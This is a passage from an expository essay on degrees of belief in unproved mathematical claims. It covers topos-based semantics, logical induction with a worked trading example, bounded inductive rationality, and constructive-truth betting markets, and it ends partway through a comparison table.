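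Ho and colleagues use this property to build a logic for proving that if one statement holds before a program runs, another holds afterwards. Their main example is the Box–Muller transform, a standard way to turn two independent, uniformly distributed random numbers into two independent numbers that follow the bell curve. The logic can express that the method works when the inputs are independent, and that the outputs are dependent when the same number is used for both inputs.

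A second party can check a proof of this kind line by line, which is more than most accounts of credence offer. But the proof only establishes a fact about the program. If a program prints a uniformly random digit, one can prove that it prints 7 with probability 0.1, but this gives no reason to have credence 0.1 in D.

### The topos of trees

In 2011, Lars Birkedal, Rasmus Møgelberg, Jan Schwinghammer and Kristian Støvring developed another topos, the topos of trees, to reason about programs that call themselves. Its stages correspond to steps of computation. A set in this topos consists of the possible partial results after one step, after two steps and so on, with a rule that takes each partial result back to the one before it. Drawing a line from each result to its predecessor produces a collection of trees.

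A claim that holds for a certain number of steps also holds for any smaller number, so its truth value is the number of steps for which it holds. This can be 0, 1, 2 and so on, or ∞ if the claim holds for all steps. The topos has an operator called "later", which marks one more step of computation. If A holds for exactly n steps, "later A" holds for n + 1. If "later A" implies A, then A holds at every step, because if A held for exactly n steps, "later A" would hold for n + 1 and could not imply A. Programmers use this rule to show that a program may refer to itself without contradiction, provided the reference comes at least one step later.

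The rule has the same form as Löb's theorem, with "later" in place of "provable", but the two notions behave differently. In the topos, A always implies "later A", whereas Peano arithmetic does not in general prove "if A, then A is provable". The counterpart of C, "it is not the case that 0 = 1 later", is false in the topos because "later A" holds at the first step for every A. Peano arithmetic does not refute C if what it proves about numbers is true.

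The topos of trees gives a natural description of a search for counterexamples. Let G* be a claim that holds for n steps if the first n even numbers from 4 on are all sums of two primes. The truth value of G* is ∞ if G is true, and otherwise it is the number of even numbers from 4 on that come before the first counterexample. The computer verification up to 4·10^18 shows that this truth value is at least about 2·10^18. One can treat C the same way by listing all possible proofs and checking whether each one ends in "0 = 1".

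With known methods, the calculation for D runs for more than 10^100 steps without producing a digit other than 7, whether D is true or false. For G*, the figure of 2·10^18 is evidence about the truth value but does not determine how likely that value is to be ∞. The verification should impress someone who thinks a counterexample would probably be small, but not someone who thinks it could easily be enormous. A credence requires a probability distribution over the truth values, and the topos gives no reason to choose one distribution over another.

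### A semantics is not a rule for setting credences

A semantics for credences specifies which claims they are about and which combinations of credences are acceptable. Anyone with an opinion on an open problem needs a rule for setting credences, which takes what a reasoner knows at a given time and returns numbers. For example, the twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Garrabrant and colleagues recall being tempted to raise their credence in it when Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs differ by less than a certain fixed number. A semantics might allow that increase, but a rule would have to determine how large it should be.

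None of the published topos accounts appears to contain such a rule. Döring and Isham begin with a measure, valuations may take any values that satisfy the axioms, and probability sheaves begin with sample spaces already equipped with measures. Prasad's decision theory comes closest. The probabilities in its gambles may vary continuously with the state of knowledge, but they are given as part of each gamble, and the theory explains only how the agent ranks the gambles. Mahadevan (2025), in *Topos Causal Models*, applies toposes to cause and effect, representing the effect of an intervention as a smaller model inside a larger one, but does not assign credences to mathematical claims.

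Running logical induction inside a topos is therefore the most promising suggestion, since logical induction does supply a rule. A logical inductor is a sequence of daily credences that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit without limit. Each day's credences come from a finite calculation, which has the same result in every topos with natural numbers, so the credence in D on a given day would be the same fraction inside the topos as outside.

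Not all of the guarantees about these credences would hold in every topos. In ordinary mathematics, a logical inductor's credences approach a limit that is coherent over all of arithmetic. In Martin Hyland's effective topos, every function from natural numbers to natural numbers is computable. If the limit existed there for all sentences, it would be a computable assignment of coherent credences to all of arithmetic, which is impossible. A version of logical induction that held in every topos would have to replace this guarantee with one about finitely many days, such as a bound on how much a particular betting strategy can win by a given day.

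## Logical induction

Logical induction keeps classical logic. It allows better-informed gamblers to win money from the reasoner, but no gambler with modest computing power may win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor proposed this standard in *Logical Induction* and gave an algorithm that meets it.

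### The criterion

The credences are prices in a market. On each day n, a computable function P_n gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1, and traders may buy or sell any number of tickets, including fractions, at that price. A deductive process adds theorems to a list over time. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

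A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem on that day's list true. Sentences that begin with a quantifier are treated as single units with no internal structure, so many plausible worlds contradict arithmetic in ways nobody has yet discovered. D is the claim that the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7. As long as the list does not settle D, it is true in some plausible worlds and false in others.

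A trader is a program that produces a trading rule each day. The rule specifies how many tickets to buy or sell as a function of all prices through that day. A trader is efficient if it produces the rule for day n in time polynomial in n. The rule must also be continuous, so a tiny change in a price can only slightly change the trade. For example, without estimating whether A is true, a trader might compare the prices of A and not-not-A, buy tickets on the cheaper one in proportion to the difference, and sell the same number on the other.

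A trader's net worth in a given world is its cash, plus $1 for every ticket it holds on a sentence true in that world, minus $1 for every such ticket it has sold. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over every day and every world plausible on that day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one ticket a day. Until the sentence appears on the list, the trader has lost everything it spent in some plausible worlds. From then on, every ticket is worth $1 in all plausible worlds, and the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit, so this market is not a logical inductor.

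A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is. Ten tickets on A at $0.20 each and ten on B at $0.30 each cost $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, the tickets are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. A market that pays out only on constructive proofs would have to value them differently.

The criterion allows isolated mistakes. Someone who has calculated the digit can profit from a wrong price for D, but could make an unlimited profit only if the price stayed wrong by some fixed amount after the list had settled D.

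### Six days of trading

Let f be a slow program that always outputs an even number, although nobody has proved this in general. On day n, two traders bet on the sentence "f(n) is even" using tickets that pay $1 if it is true, and the calculation finishes overnight. One trader, which has noticed the pattern, starts with $1 and values every ticket at $1. The other starts with $9 and values every ticket at 50 cents, as if odd and even outputs were equally likely.

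Each trader buys 4 × its money × (its valuation − the price) tickets, or sells if the result is negative. The factor 4 is the largest that prevents the first trader from ever losing more than it has. The two trades cancel when the price is the average of the two valuations, weighted by the traders' money. On day 1 this price is 0.1·1 + 0.9·0.5 = 0.55. The first trader then buys 1.8 tickets for 99 cents and gains 81 cents when f(1) turns out to be even.

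| Day | First trader's money | Price of "f(n) is even" | Tickets bought | Profit overnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | 0.55 | 1.80 | $0.81 |
| 2 | $1.81 | 0.59 | 2.96 | $1.21 |
| 3 | $3.02 | 0.65 | 4.22 | $1.47 |
| 4 | $4.50 | 0.72 | 4.95 | $1.36 |
| 5 | $5.86 | 0.79 | 4.85 | $1.01 |
| 6 | $6.86 | 0.84 | 4.31 | $0.68 |

The price rises because the trader with the better prediction has more money to bet each day. That trader's daily profit eventually shrinks as the mispricing shrinks. The trader can never win more than the other trader's $9, so it does not exploit the market. If it had instead faced a bookmaker who held the price at 0.55 and took the other side of every bet, its money would have grown by 81 per cent a day for ever.

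If f(6) had been odd, the first trader would have lost $3.63, and the price on day 7 would have been 0.66. The price can therefore recover from a false pattern, and nobody has to decide in advance which patterns are real.

### The algorithm

The published algorithm does the same thing with every efficient trader at once.

1. **List the traders.** No algorithm can decide whether a given program always runs in polynomial time. The algorithm therefore lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and stops the program whenever it exceeds the time that the polynomial allows. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.
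2. **Cap their losses.** For each trader and each whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy of the trader with a budget of b dollars. It scales down the copy's trades whenever they could push its losses above b in some plausible world. It needs copies with every budget because nobody knows beforehand how much a successful trader must risk.
3. **Combine them.** The copy of trader k with budget b gets the weight 2^(−k−b), and the weighted sum of all the copies is one large trader, the trading firm. Trader k starts on day k, so on any given day only finitely many traders are active.
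4. **Set the prices.** The algorithm looks for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whatever the world is like.

Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Suppose that, from any set of trial prices, each price is raised by the number of tickets the firm would buy or lowered by the number it would sell, but never goes above 1 or below 0. This adjustment is continuous because the trading rules are, so the theorem implies that it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm neither buys nor sells any ticket priced strictly between 0 and 1. It may still buy tickets for $1 or sell them for nothing, but neither trade can make a profit. In the toy market, the price of 0.55 on day 1 is such a fixed point.

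The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm tries sets of fractions in turn until one is close enough. The firm then gains less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 dollar over all days.

Suppose some efficient trader exploited this market. One of its budgeted copies would do so too, and the firm includes that copy's trades, scaled down by a fixed factor. All the other copies together could cost the firm at most $2, because the sum of b·2^(−k−b) over all k and b is 2. The firm's possible gains would therefore have no upper limit. But those gains cannot reach $1, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

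### Convergence and coherence

Each main theorem describes a regularity that the prices must have, because a trader could exploit any market without it. The simplest is that the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy one ticket at the low price, sell it at the high one and earn at least 20 cents each time. The trader must limit its holdings. If it bought 10 tickets, then 100, then 1,000, it would also profit from each round, but its possible losses would be unbounded, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

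The limiting prices are coherent over all of arithmetic. Theorems have limit 1, refutable sentences have limit 0, and if A and B exclude each other, the limit for "A or B" is the sum of the limits for A and B. If one of these conditions failed by some fixed amount, a trader could wait until the prices had nearly settled and the relevant theorem was on the list, and then collect roughly that amount every day.

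Logical induction is consistent with the fact that no algorithm assigns coherent credences to all of arithmetic, because an algorithm calculates each day's prices but no algorithm calculates their limits. For the same reason, no computable function gives, for each theorem A, a day by which the price of A is close to 1. With such a function, we could decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching the sentence's price after the given day. If the sentence is a theorem, we would eventually find a proof. If it is not, its limiting price is below 1, so we would eventually see a price too low for a theorem.

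Convergence and coherence alone don't make credences useful, because a useful credence has to be available before the proof. A reasoner who gives every sentence credence 0 until someone proves it, and 1 afterwards, also ends up with credence 1 in exactly the theorems.

### Patterns that outpace proof

Suppose an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, one for each day. The price of Aₙ on day n then approaches 1, however quickly the lengths of the proofs grow. If the price kept falling below 0.9, a trader could buy one ticket, wait for the proof, make at least 10 cents and start again. Each wait might be enormous, but the trader could repeat this without limit. *Logical Induction* compares this convergence to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

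Let Gₙ be the claim that 2·10^n is the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture G is true, every Gₙ is a theorem, since one can write out the two primes and check them. The probability that a logical inductor assigns to Gₙ on day n therefore approaches 1, even though 2·10^n soon far exceeds the range computers have searched. This holds even if Peano arithmetic cannot prove G.

Prices also come to reflect logical connections between claims before anyone has settled the claims themselves. For every n, exactly one of the ten sentences "the 10^n-th digit of π is 0" to "the 10^n-th digit of π is 9" is true, and the sum of their prices on day n approaches 1 as n grows. Because 7 is odd, the price of "the 10^n-th digit is odd" cannot fall below the price of "the 10^n-th digit is a 7" by any fixed amount infinitely often. The general theorem covers any sequence of linear inequalities between truth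 values that an efficient program can write down.

Analogies link claims more loosely. In the discussion under Yuan's post, Benson-Tilsen considers two sequences of hard claims about different kinds of object, where corresponding claims are usually both true or both false. The day-n prices of corresponding claims come to agree, except where a difference between the claims helps to predict the truth. The category theorist Mike Shulman replied that few of the analogies mathematicians use are likely to match claims one to one along two sequences.

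Conditional prices are defined as in ordinary probability theory. Prices conditional on L, a weaker statement related to G, form a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic with L as an extra axiom. Now that L has been proved, its price must approach 1, so the ordinary price of G and its price conditional on L converge. But the price of G does not have to jump to the value given by Bayes' theorem on the day the proof appears. Other traders may have bet on G for other reasons in the meantime, and the theorems do not determine how much weight each reason should get.

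Prices conditional on a false claim have weaker support. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, mathematicians could sensibly say that a counterexample would yield an elliptic curve that was not modular. Early prices may reflect such reasoning, because plausible worlds with a counterexample remain until the list rules them out. But the price of a refuted claim converges to 0, and *Logical Induction* gives no guarantee about prices conditional on such a claim.

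### The digits of π

For claims that look random, an efficient reasoner may be able to do no better than learn how often they are true. Let Dₙ be the sentence "the 10^n-th decimal digit of π is a 7", so that D is D₁₀₀. An efficient program can write down Dₙ, but known methods take more than 10^n steps to calculate the digit.

The relevant theorem uses weightings. A weighting gives each n a weight wₙ between 0 and 1, and the weights have an infinite sum. An efficient program must produce the rule for wₙ, which may depend continuously on the prices up to day n. Let tᵢ be 1 if Dᵢ is true and 0 otherwise. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 0.1 if, for every such weighting,

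(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ) approaches 0.1.

If the sequence is pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient method can pick out a part of it in which 7s are unusually common or rare, then the price of Dₙ on day n approaches 0.1. If the price did not approach 0.1, it would be too low or too high by at least some fixed amount on infinitely many days. If it were too low, a trader could buy tickets on those days. About one ticket in ten would pay out, because the trader's purchases form one of the permitted weightings. The trader would therefore make an average profit on each ticket, and its winnings would grow without limit.

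Nobody has proved the assumption about π. Even a proof that π is normal would not prove it, because normality concerns the digits as a whole. The positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on make up a vanishing fraction of the digits, and a normal number could have a 7 in all of these positions.

The choice of digit positions also matters, because an efficient trader has enough time on day n to calculate the n-th digit of π. The price of "the n-th digit is a 7" must therefore approach its truth value, 0 or 1, rather than 0.1. *Logical Induction* instead uses positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows much faster than 10^n.

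Good prices can look poorly calibrated. Suppose the first sentence in a sequence is true if one remote digit of π is even, the next 10 are all true if a second digit is even, the next 100 if a third is, and so on. If nobody can predict these digits, 0.5 is the right price for every sentence. But each block is much longer than all the earlier blocks combined, so the latest digit determines whether most of the sentences so far are true, and the proportion of true sentences swings back and forth forever. A stronger version of the theorem still gives the price 0.5, because it covers only weightings that leave enough time between bets to learn the earlier results.

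### Claims that the axioms leave open

If Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the limit of its price lies strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of such a sentence approached 0. A trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on a ticket once the price was below ½, 25 cents on another once it was below ¼, and so on. The trader would keep collecting tickets without ever spending more than $1. Since Peano arithmetic does not refute the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which it is true and every ticket is worth $1. The trader's possible gains would have no upper limit, so the price cannot approach 0.

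This theorem applies to C, the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, if everything Peano arithmetic proves about numbers is true. It shows only that the limiting credence in C is neither 0 nor 1, so the limit need not be as high as most mathematicians' credence in C. A further theorem gives a minimum distance from 0 and 1 that is larger for simpler sentences, up to a constant that nobody has calculated.

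Prices get much closer to 0 or 1 for statements about concrete computations. Let g be any computable function, however fast it grows. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the price on day n of "no proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic has fewer than g(n) symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. C rules out proofs of every length, and its price can stay much lower because some plausible worlds contain a "proof" of 0 = 1 whose length is larger than every ordinary number. Similarly, if a program never halts but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, the price of "it halts" has a positive limit, while the price on day n of "it halts within g(n) steps" approaches 0.

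The limiting price of G is 1 if Peano arithmetic proves G, 0 if Peano arithmetic refutes it, and strictly between the two otherwise. In the last case, G is true and each of its instances has a limiting price of 1, but G itself never becomes certain. Some philosophers and logicians, beginning with Haim Gaifman, have held that credence in a general claim should approach 1 as a reasoner verifies all its instances. No computable method can meet this condition and also have coherent credences in the limit.

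### Sentences about the market's own prices

The prices come from an algorithm, so arithmetic can express claims about them. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.8". If the price is below 0.8, the sentence is true and a ticket is worth $1, so traders should buy. If the price is 0.8 or more, the sentence is false and they should sell. If a trader bought at every price below 0.8 and sold at every other price, its orders would not balance at any price. Logical induction requires continuous trading rules mainly to exclude such traders.

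The price of χₙ on day n approaches 0.8, so closely that no efficient trader can reliably tell whether it lies just above or just below. The proportion of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ comes arbitrarily close to 0.8 infinitely often, though it need not stay close.

A related theorem concerns introspection. If the price of Aₙ on day n lies clearly between two bounds, then the day-n price of the sentence "the price of Aₙ on day n lies between these bounds" approaches 1 as n grows. This is a computable approximation to the self-knowledge in the theorem of Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász, with small errors that disappear only in the limit.

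The current price of a claim also approaches the current expectation of its price on any suitable later day. If traders could foresee that the price would rise, they would buy now, which would raise it immediately.

### No guarantee for a particular day

All these theorems are about infinitely many days, whereas a mathematician usually wants a credence in one claim now. A logical inductor whose prices are changed on finitely many days is still a logical inductor, because traders can gain only a limited amount on those days. The price of D could be 0.99 for the first billion days without violating the criterion. The theorem about Dₙ guarantees prices close to 0.1 from some day on, but nobody can say whether that day comes before day 100.

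Logical induction therefore allows a credence of 0.1 in D but does not favor it. It also does not determine how much the early signs against the 3SUM hypothesis should have lowered anyone's credence in it. A reasoner could treat the hypothesis as one of a long sequence of similar conjectures and base a credence on how often those turn out to be true. But a single conjecture belongs to many sequences, and the theorems do not guarantee that the relevant one will be identified by any particular day.

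The published algorithm is also extremely slow. To cap the traders' losses, it checks every way of labelling the unanalysed sentences in the theorems listed so far as true or false. With 400 such sentences, there are 2^400 labellings, or about 10^120. If the list on day 100 contains all theorems with proofs of at most 100 characters, it will easily include that many sentences. Finding a price that day with the algorithm as written would therefore take longer than calculating the 10^100th digit of π.

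*Logical Induction* does not present its algorithm as practical. It compares it with Ray Solomonoff's ideal method for predicting observations, which considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. No computer can run that method, but practical programs that combine the predictions of many experts follow the same idea. One could likewise build a small market from fast traders in a narrow field and find approximate prices by standard optimisation methods. The construction also works for other classes of trader, such as those that run in linear time, though the resulting prices then reflect fewer patterns. The theorems do not guarantee that the small market would predict well, so that would have to be tested by experiment.

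Corfield objected in the same discussion that logical induction does little to explain how a mathematician arrives at a reasoned degree of belief in a particular conjecture. One cannot direct the market's computation towards G, or towards finding lemmas that bear on it. Benson-Tilsen replied that if mathematicians have a repeatable procedure for making good guesses, an efficient program could presumably imitate it, and a trader using this program would force the prices to be at least as accurate. This is a fair defence of the criterion, but it does not help anyone who has not yet found the procedure.

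Corfield also described how old facts can support a new idea. Someone might be 50 per cent sure of a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off. A friend points out that for height 0 the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. The person already knew the area of the ring, but not that the formula agreed with it. If the chance that the formula is wrong but still passes this test is 0.1, confidence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent. A logical inductor can use such discoveries once some trader bets on them. But it finds new ideas only by going through all possible programs, which explains little about how people think of formulas.

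The prices also depend on which theory supplies the theorems. In a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic, the price of C stays away from 1 for ever, whereas in one for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory it converges to 1, because set theory proves C. The criterion gives no reason to trust one theory over the other. If the theory is inconsistent, every market counts as a logical inductor, because once the list of theorems contains a contradiction, no plausible worlds remain and no trader can make further gains.

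### From prices to decisions

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer developed a related standard for decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a sequence of choices. Each time it picks an option, estimates the reward and then receives the actual reward. It also has access to efficiently computable hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must satisfy two conditions:

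- in the long run, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average;
- if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often and the agent keeps rejecting it, the agent must have tested it so often that its total shortfall, promised rewards minus actual ones, grows without limit.

Suppose the agent must repeatedly choose between 5 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if a remote digit of π, new each time, is a 7. One hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises 9 cents. If the digits are pseudorandom, tickets pay 10 cents on average, so when the agent tests the hypothesis by taking tickets, its winnings will not fall further and further short of what was promised. The agent therefore cannot keep rejecting the hypothesis with estimates below 9 cents, and its estimates must eventually reach at least that amount. By the first condition, it must also earn that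 much on average, which it can do only by usually taking the ticket.

The agent considers only the choices it faces, so it avoids assigning credences to every sentence of arithmetic and can run in only slightly more time than the hypotheses it tests. But it lacks a coherent set of credences, even in the limit. Its guarantees are still asymptotic, so an agent that gets one chance to bet on D may choose either option without violating the standard.

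Levine suggests using logical induction when programs have to predict one another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot is a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. Peano arithmetic proves this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that both cooperate. But FairBot defects against an opponent that is merely likely to cooperate, just as it does against one that is sure to defect. The price of "the opponent cooperates" would give FairBot a degree of confidence while it searches for a proof. For a single unfamiliar opponent, this price has no guarantee, just like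 the price of D.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use Solomonoff induction to study mutual prediction. Their agents have credences about whole universes, including their own future actions, and revise them by Bayes' theorem. For the predictions to converge to the truth, the actual universe must be among the agent's hypotheses, which is hard to ensure when that universe contains other agents predicting the first. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem with a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about the likely outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The oracle may answer at random in borderline cases, which avoids paradoxes much as continuous trading does in a market.

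No algorithm can replace the oracle. Such an algorithm would have to answer "yes" for every program that outputs 1 and "no" for every program that outputs 0, and these two sets of programs are recursively inseparable, like the provable and refutable sentences of arithmetic. A logical inductor avoids this obstacle because it may give wrong answers on any finite number of days.

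## Markets that pay out on constructive truth

A logical inductor's tickets get their value from a list of theorems, so the price of a ticket on the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent depends on which theory supplies the list. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, designed a market that doesn't need such a list. Its tickets pay according to the outcome of a game about numbers, and a calculation decides who has won. They also want to use a market to explain why anyone should trust a formal theory. Ideally, the explanation would be that traders who rely on the theory make money.

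### Settling by larger and larger windows

Some claims are easy to bet on without a theory. A calculation settles D, the claim about the remote digit of π, so the bookmaker can pay when the calculation ends. If a claim has the form "some number passes this test", the bookmaker can pay when someone produces such a number. For Goldbach's conjecture G, the bookmaker can give the ticket holder $1 at once and demand it back if a counterexample turns up. The same rule works for C, which a proof of "0 = 1" would refute.

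The twin prime conjecture fits neither rule. It is the statement that for every n there is a pair of twin primes above n, and no finite search can confirm or refute this.

If a market settled such claims on day t as though the numbers stopped at t, and corrected the payment every day, it would pay out on some false claims and never reverse the payment. For example, the claim "there is an x at least as large as every y" is false, because x + 1 is larger than x. But on each day t, the number t is at least as large as every number up to t, so a ticket holder would never have to return the $1.

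A payout rule is an algorithm that takes a claim and a day and returns an amount, which should tend to 1 over time if the claim is true and to 0 if it is false. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no payout rule works for all of arithmetic. Saying that the amounts tend to 1 means that for every margin there is a day such that on every later day the amount is within that margin of 1, which is a claim with three alternating quantifiers. A rule that worked for all of arithmetic would therefore turn every claim with four alternating quantifiers into an equivalent claim with three, which contradicts a version of Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth.

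A sentence with two quantifiers is enough to make a payout rule impossible. Suppose for simplicity that the amounts are fractions, and let Q be the sentence "there is a day after which the payout on Q is never above ½".

1. If Q is true, its payout tends to 1 and so stays above ½ from some day on. Then Q is false.
2. If Q is false, its payout tends to 0 and so stays below ½ from some day on. Then Q is true.

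### A game between two bettors

The market uses a game that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka introduced to explain quantifiers. A verifier tries to show that a claim is true, and a falsifier tries to show that it is false. The verifier chooses a number for each "there is", and the falsifier chooses one for each "for every". Once they have replaced all the quantifiers, a calculation shows whether the resulting statement is true.

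Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh let each player choose a finite set of numbers instead of a single number, and turn the moves into rules for exchanging tickets. The holder of a ticket on "there is an x such that P(x)" may exchange it for a ticket on a finite disjunction, such as "P(3) or P(8)". The holder of a ticket on "for every x, P(x)" must accept in exchange a ticket on a finite conjunction whose numbers the opponent chooses, such as "P(2) and P(5)".

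Suppose someone holds a ticket on "there is an x at least as large as every y" and chooses 3 and 8. The ticket is now on "3 is at least as large as every y, or 8 is". The opponent answers with 9, and the ticket is worthless. The opponent can always win this way because they choose y after the holder chooses x. In the daily windows, the limits on x and y grew together, so some allowed x was always at least as large as every allowed y.

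The holder's task is easier when they can name a finite set of candidates instead of just one. For example, the classical proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational gives two candidates without showing which one works. *Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable*, an online post about the same market, points out that the holder of a ticket on this claim may name both.

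### A claim and its negation

Negation swaps the two players, so if one holds a ticket on P, the opponent holds a ticket on not-P. The holder of P pays p, the holder of not-P pays 1 − p, and the winner takes the whole dollar. The prices of P and not-P therefore add up to exactly 1 every day, and not-not-P always has the same price as P.

Weatherson's tickets can coherently be priced at 0.3 for A and 0.2 for not-A. In this market, if not-A is priced at 0.2, A must be priced at 0.8. The market pays out on constructive truth, but it still prices "A or not A" at 1.

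The market treats excluded middle unevenly. It first rewrites every claim so that all the quantifiers are at the front. There is often more than one way to do this, and classically equivalent versions can lead to different games.

The statement "every program either halts or never halts" gives different games depending on when the holder must answer. In one version, the opponent names a program and a step u, and the holder must then name a step x such that the program halts at step x or does not halt at step u. The holder can always win by repeating u. In another version, the holder must name x after hearing the program but before hearing u. A computable strategy that always won this second game would reveal which programs halt, so no such strategy exists.

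### Three theorems

The participants are all the programs that run in polynomial time. Each program has one part that trades and another that plays the games. Each program starts with some money, and the total across all programs is finite. A program exploits the market if its cash is bounded below but not above. Only cash counts, whereas *Logical Induction* also counts the value of a trader's tickets in each plausible world.

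Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh first prove that no program exploits the market. Each pair of opponents puts in a dollar and takes out at most a dollar, so the programs together can never have more cash than they started with.

They also prove that every price converges, using the usual argument that if a price did not converge, a program could buy low and sell high forever. For this to work, the program must still have its ticket when the price recovers, but an opponent can force the holder of a "for every" ticket to exchange it. The program can avoid this by trading whichever of P and not-P begins with "there is", since only the holder can choose to exchange that ticket.

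A claim is constructively true if a single computable strategy for the verifier beats every computable strategy for the falsifier, and constructively false if the same holds with the players exchanged. The main theorem is that the price of a constructively true claim tends to 1 and the price of a constructively false claim tends to 0. If the price of a constructively true claim kept falling below 0.9, a program could repeatedly buy tickets, play the winning strategy and collect a dollar for each ticket.

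The holder of a ticket on C never has to make a move, while the opponent has to name a proof of "0 = 1". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, C is constructively true, and under this result its price should tend to 1. That never happens in a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic. The same goes for G if G is true, even if Peano arithmetic cannot prove it.

### Opponents who never move

The proof of the main theorem has a gap. Players may pass, so that a program can spend several days calculating its next move, and the rules set no deadline. An opponent who is going to lose can therefore pass forever, and the holder of the ticket on C, who paid for it, never collects the dollar.

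No change to the rules can make the full theorem hold if an algorithm calculates the prices. Consider any claim of the form "there is an x such that for every y, P(x, y)", where a calculation settles P(x, y).

1. If the claim is true, the verifier has a computable winning strategy, which is to name an x that works.
2. If it is false, every x has a y for which P(x, y) fails. The falsifier can find one by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on.
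3. Every such claim is therefore constructively true or constructively false, and by the theorem its price tends to 1 or 0 accordingly.
4. The prices would then be a payout rule for claims with two quantifiers, and the sentence Q shows that there is no such rule.

A deadline for each move would still help with claims like C and G. Opponents would lose if they had not named a proof of "0 = 1" or an even number by a certain day. But for claims with two quantifiers, a player whose winning strategy is a long search could run out of time. A deadline would also undermine the proof that prices converge, because a trader waiting for a price to recover would have to exchange its ticket in the meantime.

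### Claims that neither player can be sure to win

Some claims are neither constructively true nor constructively false. An example is the claim that for every program there is a number y such that the program halts within y steps if it halts at all. No algorithm can find y for every program, so the verifier has no computable winning strategy. The falsifier has none either, because it must begin by naming finitely many programs, and some verifier has a table of suitable numbers for exactly those programs and so beats it. The main theorem does not apply to such claims, so the price could converge to any value.

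The verifier can win if the rules allow taking back moves. The verifier first names y = 0. If the falsifier shows that the program halts at step 500, the verifier takes back the 0 and names 500. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that a formal proof can be read as a computable strategy for this kind of game. They suggest measuring a theory's strength by the most money a program could make if it traded and played only according to the theory.

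The post recommends reading the price of "there is an x such that for every y, P(x, y)" as the probability that traders will find an x for which they find no y that makes P(x, y) false. The price should therefore be lower if a suitable x exists but is very hard to find. This is open to the same objection as Weatherson's tickets, that the price measures the chance of discovery rather than the chance of truth.

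According to the post, there are also no results about prices before they converge, such as a price of 0.1 for a claim about a remote digit of π. No theorems connect the prices of different claims, except those of a claim and its negation. Programs place separate orders for each claim, and a program that compares claims has to estimate the other prices itself. So the market gives no guidance about D until somebody computes the digit.

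### Logical induction with stages of knowledge

One could also combine markets with constructive logic by keeping logical induction but replacing its worlds, which make each sentence true or false, with the stages of Kripke models. A ticket on A would be worth $1 at stages where A holds and nothing at the others, so tickets on A and not-A could both be worthless at the same stage.

The nearest published treatment, Kosoy's *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* (2017), replaces the worlds with the points of any compact Polish space (roughly, a space in which every infinite sequence of points accumulates somewhere). A shrinking series of closed regions represents the theorems arriving over time, and each day's prices come from a probability distribution over the points. Kosoy proved that for every such space and any given list of traders, there is a market that none of them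 can exploit. The stages form such a space, because each rule they must obey can be broken into conditions on finitely many sentences at a time. But Kosoy set aside questions of computation and did not discuss intuitionistic logic.

No published work appears to work through the theorems of *Logical Induction* with Kripke stages, so the rest of the argument is new and relies only on the published proofs. The market's list of theorems has to come from Heyting arithmetic, because if it contained every instance of excluded middle, only the classical worlds would remain as stages.

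The algorithm needs few changes. The prices it chooses limit the trading firm's daily gain under every assignment of true and false, even a contradictory one, so this step works for stages without modification. The step that caps traders' losses must check which combinations of sentences are plausible. One group of sentences can hold while a second group fails at a plausible stage exactly when the listed theorems and the first group do not together imply the disjunction of the second. An algorithm can check this if sentences that begin with a quantifier count as single units, because intuitionistic propositional logic is decidable.

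| Result for logical inductors | What the proof needs | With Kripke stages |
|---|---|---|
| Some computable market is a logical inductor | tickets worth between $0 and $1, and a finite test of plausibility | still holds |
| Prices converge | tickets worth between $0 and $1 | still holds |
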